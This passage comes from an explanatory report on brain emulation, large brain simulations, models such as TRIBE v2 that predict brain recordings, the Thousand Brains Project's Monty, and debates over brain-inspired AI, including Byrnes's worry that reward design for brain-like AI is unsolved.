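A perfect map with correct synapse strengths would contain much of what a person had learned, but it would not show how that person's brain learns. Both scenarios keep the long-term strengths fixed. If someone told such a copy a name, it might repeat the name while the resulting pattern of spikes lasted. Some synapses would also change for a few seconds. Once the activity died away and the synapses returned to their scanned strengths, no trace of the name would remain. The copy might remember its childhood but not a conversation from ten minutes earlier.

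To form memories, the model needs rules for changing its synapses. The best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Simple versions fail to reproduce the effects of firing rate and of bursts, so more elaborate models track several spikes at a time or the calcium that enters the cell. Any rule that strengthens connections between active neurons also needs something to limit the growth, because stronger synapses produce more activity, which causes further strengthening.

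These models describe changes produced in the laboratory, and nobody knows how well they predict a brain's learning over days or years. Lasting change also depends on chemistry that the models mostly omit. Even larval zebrafish can't learn to ignore a repeated stimulus long-term without making new proteins.

The necessary measurements are very hard to make. Electron and expansion microscopy can show a synapse in full detail, but only after the animal has died, so neither can show the same synapse before and after learning. Methods that work in living tissue miss much of the structure or cover few cells.

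Mistakes in the plasticity rules might also go unnoticed at first. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can stop people from forming new memories while leaving them able to talk and recall old ones. A copy with faulty plasticity could similarly pass a short test, then behave less and less like the person over weeks. Existing tests are far too short to detect this. ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, tests how well models predict 30 seconds of a larval zebrafish's brain activity.

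Researchers may only have to work out the rules for each type of neuron once, because neurons of the same type probably follow similar rules in different people. But they have to measure the wiring separately in each brain.

Plasticity also affects how accurate the simulated body must be. A person's motor skills are tuned to the length and weight of their own limbs, and hormones from the body influence mood. Some researchers conclude that a faithful copy needs a close replica of the original body. Others point out that people remain themselves after losing a limb or receiving a cochlear implant. An emulated brain might learn to use a generic body, but only if its synapses can change.

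### What supercomputers have simulated

Supercomputers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 80 | 578 seconds |
| Whole human brain, Fudan University (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 65 to 119 seconds |
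| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | about 32 seconds |

Fudan University's Digital Twin Brain has the right number of neurons but very little information about how they connect. The team used scans of one of its own members, which divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide. Each cube contains about two million neurons on average. The scans gave rough estimates of how strongly the cubes are linked, and software assigned connections between individual neurons by probability. Schons estimates that a real neuron has five to ten times as many synapses as one in the model. (If so, a human brain has more than the 170 trillion assumed above, and a copy would need more memory.)

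The team adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans taken while the person viewed and judged pictures. Across the cortex, simulated and real signals correlated at 0.75. After further training, the model's predictions of how the person would rate the pictures' emotional content correlated at 0.66 with the actual ratings. These results show that the model can imitate some large-scale patterns, but not that its neurons are connected correctly, because a scan signal averages over so many cells that countless wiring patterns could produce it.

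Limited memory helps explain the missing synapses. The 14,012 chips had 16 gigabytes each, or 224 terabytes in total, which is less than five bytes per synapse. The model ran slowly mainly because the chips spent much of their time waiting for spikes from one another.

The mouse simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has far fewer neurons but represents each in more detail, as a branching tree of compartments. It covers 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), which helped build it. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports that the run used 145,728 of the machine's processing units. The speed in the table comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The model includes only the cortex, so it leaves out most of the mouse's 70 million neurons. The researchers built it from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, so it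 does not copy the wiring of any individual mouse.

Simulations are still getting larger. *CerebroSim* describes a simulator for the LineShine supercomputer that handles networks on the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as Fudan's. It defines the frontier of this work as turning biological scale into "sustained parallel efficiency", which is a computer engineering goal that a network with random connections could meet.

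Speed also matters for accuracy, because fitting a model to one person means running it many times with different settings. At Fudan's speeds, simulating five minutes of brain activity takes five to ten hours. The team first tuned a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then used the result as a starting point for the full one. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, describes large spiking simulations as poorly suited to fitting individuals because repeated runs take so long.

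### Expert dates and costs

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could arrive ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later, possibly as late as the late 2090s.

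The budget assumes that mapping will become much cheaper. Schons also estimates that, at current prices for microscopes and storage, the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, even if software did nearly all the proofreading. Recent progress gives some reason to expect costs to fall. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse map would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and could take 17 years. Schons thinks $100 million and five years might now be enough, thanks to expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. Nobody has yet used any of the three to trace a whole mammalian brain.

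In May 2026 the Allen Institute gave similar dates, putting emulation of small animals three to eight years away and emulation of a human brain "likely a few decades away". The institute's forecast is not independent, because Arkhipov, who works there, is one of the report's five authors. Schons based the report's forecasts on technology trends and conversations with dozens of experts, most of them presumably from a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Some of them also have a financial interest in it, including Philip Shiu, another of the report's authors, who owns shares in Eon Systems.

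Better AI could bring the dates forward, but Schons doubts that it will speed up every stage. Software can already do much of the tracing, while fixing, staining and expanding tissue take as long as the chemistry requires. Each new method also has to work in animals before anyone risks a human brain on it, because scanning destroys the tissue. (Whether emulation would arrive soon enough to matter depends on the progress of stand-alone AI.)

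These dates are for emulating a generic human brain, not a particular person's. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, because no single brain will supply enough. A generic brain could still become generally intelligent, as a newborn's does. But combining data from many people would blur what each of them had learned, as averaging did in Blue Brain's rat cortex. The emulation might therefore have to learn most of what an adult knows from its own experience, which would require accurate rules of plasticity.

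## The Stanford Digital Brain Project and models trained on human brain recordings

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University launched a project to predict human brain activity with a single AI model. The Stanford Digital Brain Project will record brain activity from outside the head, so it cannot trace the brain's wiring as MICrONS did in a mouse. Its researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The investor Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the work, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount. On 11 November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants, as Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models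 of the brain*.

The Rothschild Hospital Foundation (2026) coordinates a separate effort with almost the same name, the Digital Brain Project, which receives money from Meta. The project is giving nine research groups $500,000 each to record brain activity and intends to train an open model on the results.

### What the two instruments measure

Functional MRI (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen. Blood flow to active neurons increases slowly, so the signal peaks about five seconds after the event that caused it. The scanner gives one reading for each voxel, a small volume of the brain. Stanford's scanner has a 7-tesla magnet, while most earlier recordings used 3-tesla magnets, and a stronger magnet allows smaller voxels. The project's own page, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), gives the resolution as one millimetre.

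The cubic millimetre of human cortex mapped in 2024 contained about 16,000 neurons. At that density, the number of neurons sharing a voxel is

1 mm voxel: 1³ × 16,000 = 16,000 neurons

2 mm voxel: 2³ × 16,000 = 128,000 neurons

If a human brain has 170 trillion synapses in 1.2 litres, even the smaller voxel holds about 140 million of them. Two groups of neurons inside it could take turns firing without changing its reading.

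Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that electrical currents in neurons produce outside the head. It tracks activity millisecond by millisecond, but a single neuron's field is far too weak to detect, so the sensors respond only when large groups of neurons are active together. Locating those groups is hard because many arrangements of current inside the head produce the same field outside it. Stanford's version puts the sensors in a wearable helmet, which lets people move more naturally than older machines did.

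Participants will use the scanner and the helmet one after the other, so the team will never have both measurements of the same moment. The model can combine the two measurements only where the brain responds in much the same way each time. For example, if a participant's mind wanders in the scanner, the helmet data won't show it.

### The first recording campaign

The project consists of ten campaigns, each adding another area of mental function. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes while directing their attention to parts of them, then make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Most existing film-watching datasets lack recordings of people using what they see in these ways.

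The researchers will train the model in stages and measure how quickly its predictions improve with more data. They plan to test it on conditions left out of training and on other laboratories' recordings, and to compare it with simpler models. The results will help them design the next campaign.

### Doubts about feasibility and usefulness

When the project launched, The Transmitter reported that questions remained about its scientific usefulness and feasibility. The project's most ambitious idea gives good reason for doubt. Its researchers propose that a model required to match precise locations, precise timing and people's behaviour at once will describe brain activity in more detail than either instrument can record, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

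They present this as a hypothesis, and each extra kind of data would rule out some explanations. But neither instrument separates the neurons within a voxel, so any finer detail in the model would have to come from its assumptions.

Recordings from electrodes inside the brain could test those assumptions. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) describes such recordings from eight patients with implants. The activity of individual neurons reflected features of the language the patients used in conversation. If Stanford's model could predict the firing of neurons like these without being trained on such recordings, that would support the hypothesis.

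The project's medical usefulness depends on predicting how the brain responds to intervention. Daniel Yamins, one of its leaders, described the problem to Chan as moving a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one: "Where do you perturb so that will happen?" Recordings of people watching and describing scenes may not be enough to answer this, because a model can learn from them that two regions are active together without learning which one drives the other.

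The planned tests should at least show whether the model predicts new situations better than simpler methods. Stanford also intends to release the data and models for free, so other researchers could use the recordings even if the model performs poorly.

### TRIBE and the limit set by noise

Meta has already built models of this kind. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin et al., 2025) used fMRI recordings of four people who each spent more than 80 hours in the scanner watching six seasons of *Friends* and four films. Three existing AI models processed the same material. A Llama language model read the transcript, with the previous 1,024 words as context, while the other two processed the soundtrack and the preceding four seconds of video at each moment. TRIBE sampled the internal activity of all three models twice a second, and a transformer combined these samples over time to predict the activity of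 1,000 brain regions in each viewer. Meta trained only this last part and left the three existing models unchanged.

TRIBE's score was the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity, averaged over brain regions. It scored 0.32 on a season of *Friends* that was not in its training data. On material less similar to that data, including a nature documentary and a silent Charlie Chaplin film, it averaged 0.21, which won a competition among 263 teams.

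These scores look low partly because scans are noisy, and a person who watches a film twice produces two different recordings. d'Ascoli and colleagues used the correlation between the two viewings, ρ_self, to estimate the best score that any model could achieve:

ρ_max = √(2 / (1 + 1/ρ_self))

If the two viewings correlate at 0.25, for example, a perfect model would score about 0.63. On average, TRIBE's score was 0.54 of a perfect model's. The paper describes this as 54% of the explainable variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is about 29%. In regions that process sound and language, TRIBE came close to a perfect model's score.

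The ceiling counts everything that differs between viewings as noise. That includes scanner errors, but also a viewer's stray memories and second thoughts about the plot. A model could therefore score perfectly while predicting none of the thinking that people do independently of the film.

### TRIBE v2

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer version, TRIBE v2, which uses data from many more people. The team assembled 1,118 hours of fMRI from 720 people, trained the main model on 25 of them and kept the other 695 for testing. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so each point represents nearly 800,000 on average.

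The best test data came from 176 people who watched film clips in a 7-tesla scanner. TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of the typical participant's recording. Averaging removes the noise and personal quirks in a single recording, so the comparison shows that TRIBE v2 predicts a typical brain's response well. Predicting a particular person's response is harder, but the researchers could improve those predictions by training the model further on up to an hour of that person's recordings.

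Accuracy kept rising with more data and showed no sign of levelling off, which is encouraging for Stanford. But it rose with the logarithm of hours per person, so each doubling brought only about the same gain. Stanford's planned 140 hours per person would be roughly double what each of TRIBE's four viewers provided. Larger gains would have to come from better scanners, more people and more varied tasks.

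Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls TRIBE v2 "a digital twin of human neural activity". The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* uses a stricter definition, in which a digital twin represents one person's brain and researchers keep updating it with new measurements. D'Ascoli and colleagues also acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer. The model predicts how a viewer's cortex responds to a film but has no mechanism for choosing what to do next.

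### Whether a model that predicts a brain works like one

d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated some classic experiments on TRIBE v2 instead of on people. When they showed it faces, places, bodies and written words, its predicted activity rose in the areas known to respond to each. Such results suggest that the model has captured something about how the brain is organised, but they do not test whether it has the brain's internal maps.

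Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, looked in TRIBE v2 for three well-established features of the cortex. The early visual areas contain a map of what a person sees, with the left half of the view on the right side of the brain and the right half on the left. The early auditory areas contain a map of pitch. A small area called MT+ responds strongly to movement. Strawa gave TRIBE v2 the patterns, tones and moving dots that researchers use to find these features in people. To check the method, he first ran it on artificial models with and without known maps, and it distinguished the two kinds.

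TRIBE v2 had no map of left and right. Its video component averages each image's features over the whole frame, which discards their position before the brain-predicting part receives them. The model had no map of pitch either, even though its audio component doesn't average features this way. Preferred pitches across its auditory areas spanned only 0.14 octaves, compared with 2 octaves in the artificial model with a known map. Strawa suggests this may be because the training material was mostly speech and film sound.

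TRIBE v2 did correctly identify an area that responds to movement. Of the 1% of points that responded most strongly to movement, 22% fell in MT+, which covers 0.42% of the cortex. The model can therefore predict which areas respond to movement, even though it lacks the map that the early visual areas use to represent where things are. High scores on films did not reveal this gap because the average score over the whole cortex can be good even when the model gets some areas wrong.

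Language models provide another reason for caution. With only the transcript as input, TRIBE still scored 0.22, against 0.31 with text, sound and video together. Llama's developers trained it to predict text, without copying a brain, yet its internal activity helps predict what a listener's brain will do. Space Daily's *In January 2026, scientists reported that the human brain processes spoken language* (2026) describes a study in which the brain's progress from sound to meaning lined up with the successive layers of a language model.

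A shared task could explain much of this. A brain or a program that understands speech has to identify words before it can combine them into a meaning. Yamins and the philosopher Rosa Cao have argued more generally that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, so systems that master them should come to resemble one another. *What Capable Agents Must Know* makes the related claim that networks trained to perform tasks best predict neural activity across brain areas and species.

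If that is right, good predictions show that the brain and the model represent some of the same information. They are much weaker evidence of how each one computes that information or how each one learned. A child learns to talk from far less language than Llama's developers used to train it, and a match between the child's representations and Llama's would not explain the difference. In the terms used for whole brain emulation, TRIBE is a simulation, and it covers only the brain activity that a scanner can detect.

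Another difficulty, which the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta raised on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta*, 2020), is that the models that predict best may provide less understanding. Researchers can still experiment freely on such a model, as Strawa did, but they then have to check the results in people.

### Training AI on brain data

Some researchers want to use brain recordings to improve AI. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues argued that this could make AI safer. They reasoned that humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, usually cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore without causing disasters, understand what others mean and cooperate. These abilities depend on the brain's architecture and the way it learns, so neuroscience might help engineers build them into machines.

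One way to attempt this is to train a network partly on human brain recordings, as the MICrONS researchers did with recordings from mice. Brain recordings contain traces of the steps that lead up to what a person writes, which the text itself leaves out. In principle, training on those traces could favour a network that reaches its answers as people do over one that only produces the same answers.

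The argument has a gap, because human brains also lead people to deceive and harm one another. Researchers would have to identify which features of brain activity make a person careful or cooperative, then show that the recordings capture them. A voxel that averages the activity of 16,000 neurons may not capture those features.

TRIBE's results also suggest that more recordings of the same kind from the auditory and language areas would add little new information, because features from existing AI models already predict nearly all of the response there that repeats from one viewing to the next. Training on them could still change which features a network relies on, and finer recordings or harder tasks might reveal more.

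The amount of data is also a problem. A person talking non-stop at 150 words a minute would speak 126 million words in 14,000 hours, whereas developers train language models on trillions. Brain recordings contain much more information per second than a transcript, but they could only supplement ordinary training data.

A simple rule based on pixels later matched the gain from the mouse recordings. A convincing result with human data would therefore have to beat both scrambled recordings and simpler substitutes that use no brain data.

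Meta hopes that insights from TRIBE v2 will help build better AI systems. So far, existing AI has instead helped Meta model the brain, since TRIBE v2 depends on AI models that could already process video, sound and text before its training on brain scans began.

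## The Thousand Brains Project and AI designed on the brain's principles

MICrONS tried to extract the brain's methods from recordings and a wiring map. The Thousand Brains Project instead began with a theory of how the cortex works and built a system called Monty based on it. The theory comes from Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer and later co-founded the research company Numenta. The project started at Numenta and is now an independent non-profit, partly funded by the Gates Foundation, according to its public code repository, *tbp.monty*.

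### A whole object in every column

The neocortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, has a similar layered structure almost everywhere. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it consists of many copies of one unit, the cortical column, and that every column runs much the same algorithm. On this view, one column deals with vision and another with touch only because they receive different inputs.

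Hawkins proposes that every column in the cortex learns complete objects, although it senses only a small patch of the world at a time. In the usual account of vision, early areas of cortex detect edges, later areas combine them, and only the last areas represent whole objects. Movement lets a single column learn a whole object. A fingertip sliding over a mug meets a curved wall, then a rim, then a handle. If the column also tracks how far the finger has moved, it can store each feature at its location in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the mug. Thousands of columns would each hold their own model of the mug, which gives the theory its name.

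The biological inspiration comes from grid cells, neurons that track where an animal is in its surroundings. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) proposes that similar cells in one layer of each column track where a sensor is on an object, while cells in another layer represent the feature it finds there. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) say that reference frames also organise all discrete concepts, including those of society and mathematics. Their hopes for general intelligence depend on this claim, which has much less support than the idea that the brain uses coordinates for physical objects.

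### How Monty recognises a mug

Monty has sensor modules, a motor system that moves the sensors, and learning modules that stand in for columns. It stores objects as explicit three-dimensional maps and does not simulate spikes. Clay and colleagues accept any engineering solution that works better than the biological one, so Monty's success would show that the design is useful, but not that real columns work this way.

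A sensor module looks at a small patch of surface and reports its location, its colour and the direction in which it faces and curves. During learning, a module stores these reports as points on a map of the object. To recognise an object later, it goes through the following steps:

1. The first patch could belong to many places on many objects. For each stored point that might match, the module forms a hypothesis about which object it is sensing, where on the object the sensor is, and how the object is turned.
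2. The sensor moves, and every hypothesis updates its location.
3. The module compares the new patch with what its map holds at each updated location. A matching shape adds evidence to a hypothesis and a conflicting one subtracts it. A matching colour can add evidence, but a wrong colour subtracts nothing.
4. The module repeats this until one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin.

The update in the second step is

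x_new = x_old + R⁻¹ · v

Here x is the sensor's location on the object, v is the movement in the outside world, and R is the rotation that the hypothesis assumes. R⁻¹ undoes that rotation, which converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. Suppose the sensor is on the wall of a mug and moves 5 centimetres to the right. It should now meet the handle if the handle is on the right, or more smooth wall if the handle is at the back, so one movement can eliminate a whole group of hypotheses.

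Monty can also choose its movements. When a mug and a soup can are the leading candidates, it lines up the two stored maps, finds the point where they differ most, in this case the handle, and moves the sensor there. By November 2026 Monty could also generate new hypotheses when the evidence for its best one stopped growing, as *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) describes.

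When there are several sensors, their learning modules vote. If one finger may be on the mug's rim and another is 8 centimetres below it, the first finger's module can calculate where on the mug the second finger should be. It sends that location as a vote, and the second module adds evidence to any hypotheses that match. Two modules do not support each other if both rate "mug" as most likely but place the mug in different locations.

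### Tests on 77 household objects

In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects, one at a time. Monty learned each object from 14 angles, with the correct name and orientation supplied. In most tests its sensor pivoted in place like an eye. In others the sensor followed the surface like a finger, but it was still a simulated camera that measured colour and depth, not touch.

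| Test condition | Objects identified | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar angles | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensor's reports | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new angles | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new angles and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row shows that Monty relies mainly on shape, as people do. The orientation errors cover only objects that Monty identified correctly. Voting made recognition faster without much effect on accuracy. Moving to the most informative point helped slightly, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% in the finger-like version.

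The researchers then compared Monty with vision transformers, a standard type of image-recognition network. The transformers received images of the whole object, including depth, from the same 14 angles. To keep the comparison fair, Monty had to stay at one viewpoint. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about half of them from new angles. A transformer trained from scratch identified about 30%, even though it went through its training images 75 times. After eight views Monty reached 88%, but its average error in orientation was still 46 degrees.

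A transformer that had already trained on 14 million other images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty did, so Monty's advantage in naming disappeared once the transformer had enough data. The transformer was much worse at judging the objects' orientation, which its earlier training had not covered.

In another test, the systems learned the 77 objects one after another without seeing earlier ones again. Monty lost little accuracy, while the pretrained transformer forgot most of what it had learned, a weakness known as catastrophic forgetting. Monty has an easier task because it creates a new map for each object and leaves the old ones unchanged. Leadholm and colleagues reply that an earlier model with a fixed amount of memory also resisted forgetting, and that Monty ends up with about 4 million stored values, compared with the transformer's 86 million.

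The most striking figure concerns computing. Monty needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations to learn than the pretrained transformer. But nearly all of the transformer's total went on its earlier training, which covered more than 21,000 categories and which developers can reuse for other tasks. That training processed 14 million images 90 times, while adapting the network to the household objects meant processing 1,078 images 25 times. Counting only the second stage, the ratio falls to

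528,000,000 × (1,078 × 25) ÷ (14,000,000 × 90) ≈ 11,000

That still saves a lot of computation, but the saving may not last as Monty learns more, because the computation needed to recognise an object rises in proportion to the number of objects it knows.

These tests support only the conclusion that a system with three-dimensional geometry built in learns rigid shapes from very few examples. They did not include cluttered scenes, objects with moving parts, tasks that change the world, or language, several of which Leadholm and colleagues list as future work. In April 2026 the Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) reported progress on objects made of other objects and on a code base for medical ultrasound. This is useful engineering, but it is far from general intelligence.

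### A learner and a steering system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, and Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist, think the brain's training signals matter more than its coordinate systems. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system includes the cortex, the striatum (which helps select actions) and the cerebellum, and makes up over 90% of the brain's volume. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely determine its circuits, which produce hunger, pain, reflexes and the signals that train the learning system.

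*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the learning system is useless at first, like a neural network with random weights. Genes supply its architecture and learning rules but none of its knowledge. The steering system then directs what it learns by rewarding some outcomes and drawing attention to things such as faces. The steering system needs its own senses to do this. The superior colliculus, a brainstem region, can detect faces and threats without having learned what they are.

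The theory has to explain how genes can attach feelings to things that our ancestors never encountered. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, even though the steering system has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors each learn to predict one innate reaction.

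Fear of spiders shows how this would work. When a small dark thing scuttles towards a child, the brainstem makes her flinch. One Thought Assessor receives signals from across the cortex and learns which of them tend to come just before a flinch, including some that represent the concept of a spider. Later, someone tells the child that there is a spider on her back. The concept becomes active even though she sees nothing, the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch, and the steering system responds to the prediction, so she now fears spiders in general. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these circuits, and that they also underlie friendship, pride and guilt.

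### What would confirm the account

Several findings fit this account. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone expects this pattern, because innate circuits need many specialised cell types, while a learning system can repeat a few. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre and could be training many separate predictors. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a song it has memorised, which shows that a brain can compute a reward from something it has learned.

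None of this evidence is decisive. The hypothalamus also controls temperature, hormones and appetite, which might require many cell types whatever the cortex does. Studies of newborns could test the theory more directly because, if it is right, any useful behaviour they have not learned should come from outside the cortex. But Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and that learning may begin in the womb. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker reject the idea that the cortex starts without useful knowledge.

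The best evidence would be finding a Thought Assessor: cells in the striatum or amygdala that begin firing before a particular innate reaction, and whose inputs change when their predictions fail. Silencing those cells should stop a learned trigger, such as the word "spider", from causing the reaction, but leave the reflex intact. Finding that a newborn's cortex did something useful with no opportunity to learn it would count against the theory.

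Marblestone wants to map a whole mouse brain, the human steering system, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. The maps could show how many kinds of training signal the brain has and where they go. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that the work would cost from hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. He has an interest in the answer because he runs Convergent Research, which set up the brain-mapping non-profit E11 Bio.

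Even a correct theory of the brain would not prove that AI needs the same design. Marblestone acknowledged to Patel that language models learn language without the social instincts that help a child learn it. Byrnes doubts that language models can become generally intelligent, because he thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argued that they were far from being able to found a company and run it for years without help. AI systems have improved considerably since then, and his account of the brain could be right even if his forecast is wrong.

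Byrnes is also an unusual advocate, because he does not want anyone to build the system he describes. He wishes researchers would stop working out the details of the cortex's learning algorithm until they know how to make such a system safe. A brain-like AI would pursue whatever rewards its designers substituted for the brain's steering system, and nobody knows how to write rewards that would make it care about people. He expects a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could easily fall outside that range.

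### Laboratories and funders in 2026

Byrnes works at the Astera Institute, a non-profit that now funds one of the largest efforts in the field. McCaleb (2026) announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that Astera would support the work with over $1 billion in the coming decade. George co-founded Numenta with Hawkins and came to Astera from Google DeepMind. The brain uses about 20 watts and learns continuously from sparse data, which Astera takes as signs that current AI lacks some of the brain's principles. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao runs a connected programme of brain research. According to Marblestone, she hopes to reduce the training a vision system needs by building in assumptions about how surfaces enclose objects and hide one another.

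Other groups also look to the brain for ideas about AI, but they focus on different features of it. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads MURI to Build Smarter Artificial Intelligence* describes networks that combine artificial neurons with artificial astrocytes, the star-shaped support cells that most brain models omit. Biohub's *Science, Tech, and AI Leaders Convene to Launch Kempner Institute* reports that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg fund Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together.

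### Three ideas shared by neuroscience and AI

Supporters of brain-inspired AI often cite DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. It combined a convolutional network, a form of temporal-difference learning and experience replay. All three techniques have counterparts in the brain, but their histories are quite different.

Convolutional networks came from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle and place, and others that tolerate small shifts in position. Kunihiko Fukushima built both kinds into an artificial network, the neocognitron, in 1980. Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Backpropagation did not come from the brain, and Byrnes notes that real neurons are widely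 thought unable to do it in its standard form. Neuroscientists then used the trained networks to model the visual system, because they predicted its activity better than earlier models did.

Temporal-difference learning mostly went the other way. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn to expect rewards, and Sutton published the general method in 1988. A program learns from the error in its own prediction:

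δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

V is the total reward the program expects from a given situation, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the program raises its estimate for the situation it was in.

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice, and when the juice failed to come, their firing dropped. δ would be positive when the neurons fired, zero when the expected juice arrived, and negative when it didn't. Peter Dayan and others recognised the match, and so explained the puzzling recordings with an equation from computer science. Marblestone thinks their work then helped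 persuade DeepMind to use the method. If so, neuroscience provided encouragement more than the idea itself.

Experience replay has the weakest claim to a biological origin. A program stores its past experiences and trains on them again in random order, which makes better use of each one and reduces forgetting. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes DeepMind's program as partly an echo of replay in the hippocampus, where patterns of activity from waking life recur during sleep. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of hippocampal replay in rats. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues used catastrophic forgetting in artificial networks to explain why a brain would need replay.

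Marblestone told Patel that the best theories in computational neuroscience seem to have come largely from AI. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki thinks this is a mistake and that researchers should find the brain's own basic operations before borrowing words from engineers.

### More neuroscience or more computing

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and colleagues argued for more neuroscience, calling it an essential driver of progress in AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which compares an artificial animal with a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They reasoned that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and language in very little time, so the older abilities are probably the harder ones and the foundation for the rest.

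The history of AI supports only part of this argument. Convolutional networks show that neuroscience can supply an important idea, but that idea is decades old, and the transformer design used in today's language models takes little from neuroscience. Language models also acquired a great deal of knowledge and reasoning ability without first mastering an animal's skills. The argument is stronger for robots, because they have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from.

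Sutton made the opposite case in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from 2019. He argued from 70 years of AI research that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds a system back, and that general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. Chess programs won through massive search, and learned features replaced hand-designed ones in speech recognition and vision. He listed space, objects and symmetries among the things researchers should stop trying to build in. Monty builds in space and objects, and a general network given 14 million images caught up with it at naming objects, which already fits part of the pattern Sutton described.

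One reply is that the lesson is about knowledge of particular subjects and does not rule out borrowing a better way to learn. Temporal-difference learning is a general method that improves with more computing power. Byrnes expects the cortex's learning algorithm to be fairly simple, because people use it to learn things evolution never prepared them for, such as quantum mechanics. Marblestone accepts that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and looks to the brain mainly for better training signals.

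Another reply is that computing power cannot replace data that nobody has collected. A system that learns an object from one look could be valuable in a disaster zone or a clinic, even if a larger network would eventually do better. This is a good reason to build Monty, but it does not make brain-inspired design a faster route to general intelligence. Marblestone told Patel that his own research would have little practical relevance if AI transforms science within a few years. He thought about ten years was more likely, which would leave time for the maps to be useful, but only if people made a concentrated effort to produce them.

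## People working with computers, from Engelbart to AI assistants

A designer can use a computer to amplify human intelligence without a theory of the cortex. The designer needs a machine that does well what people do badly, and a way for people and the machine to work together. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, spent the 1960s working out both.

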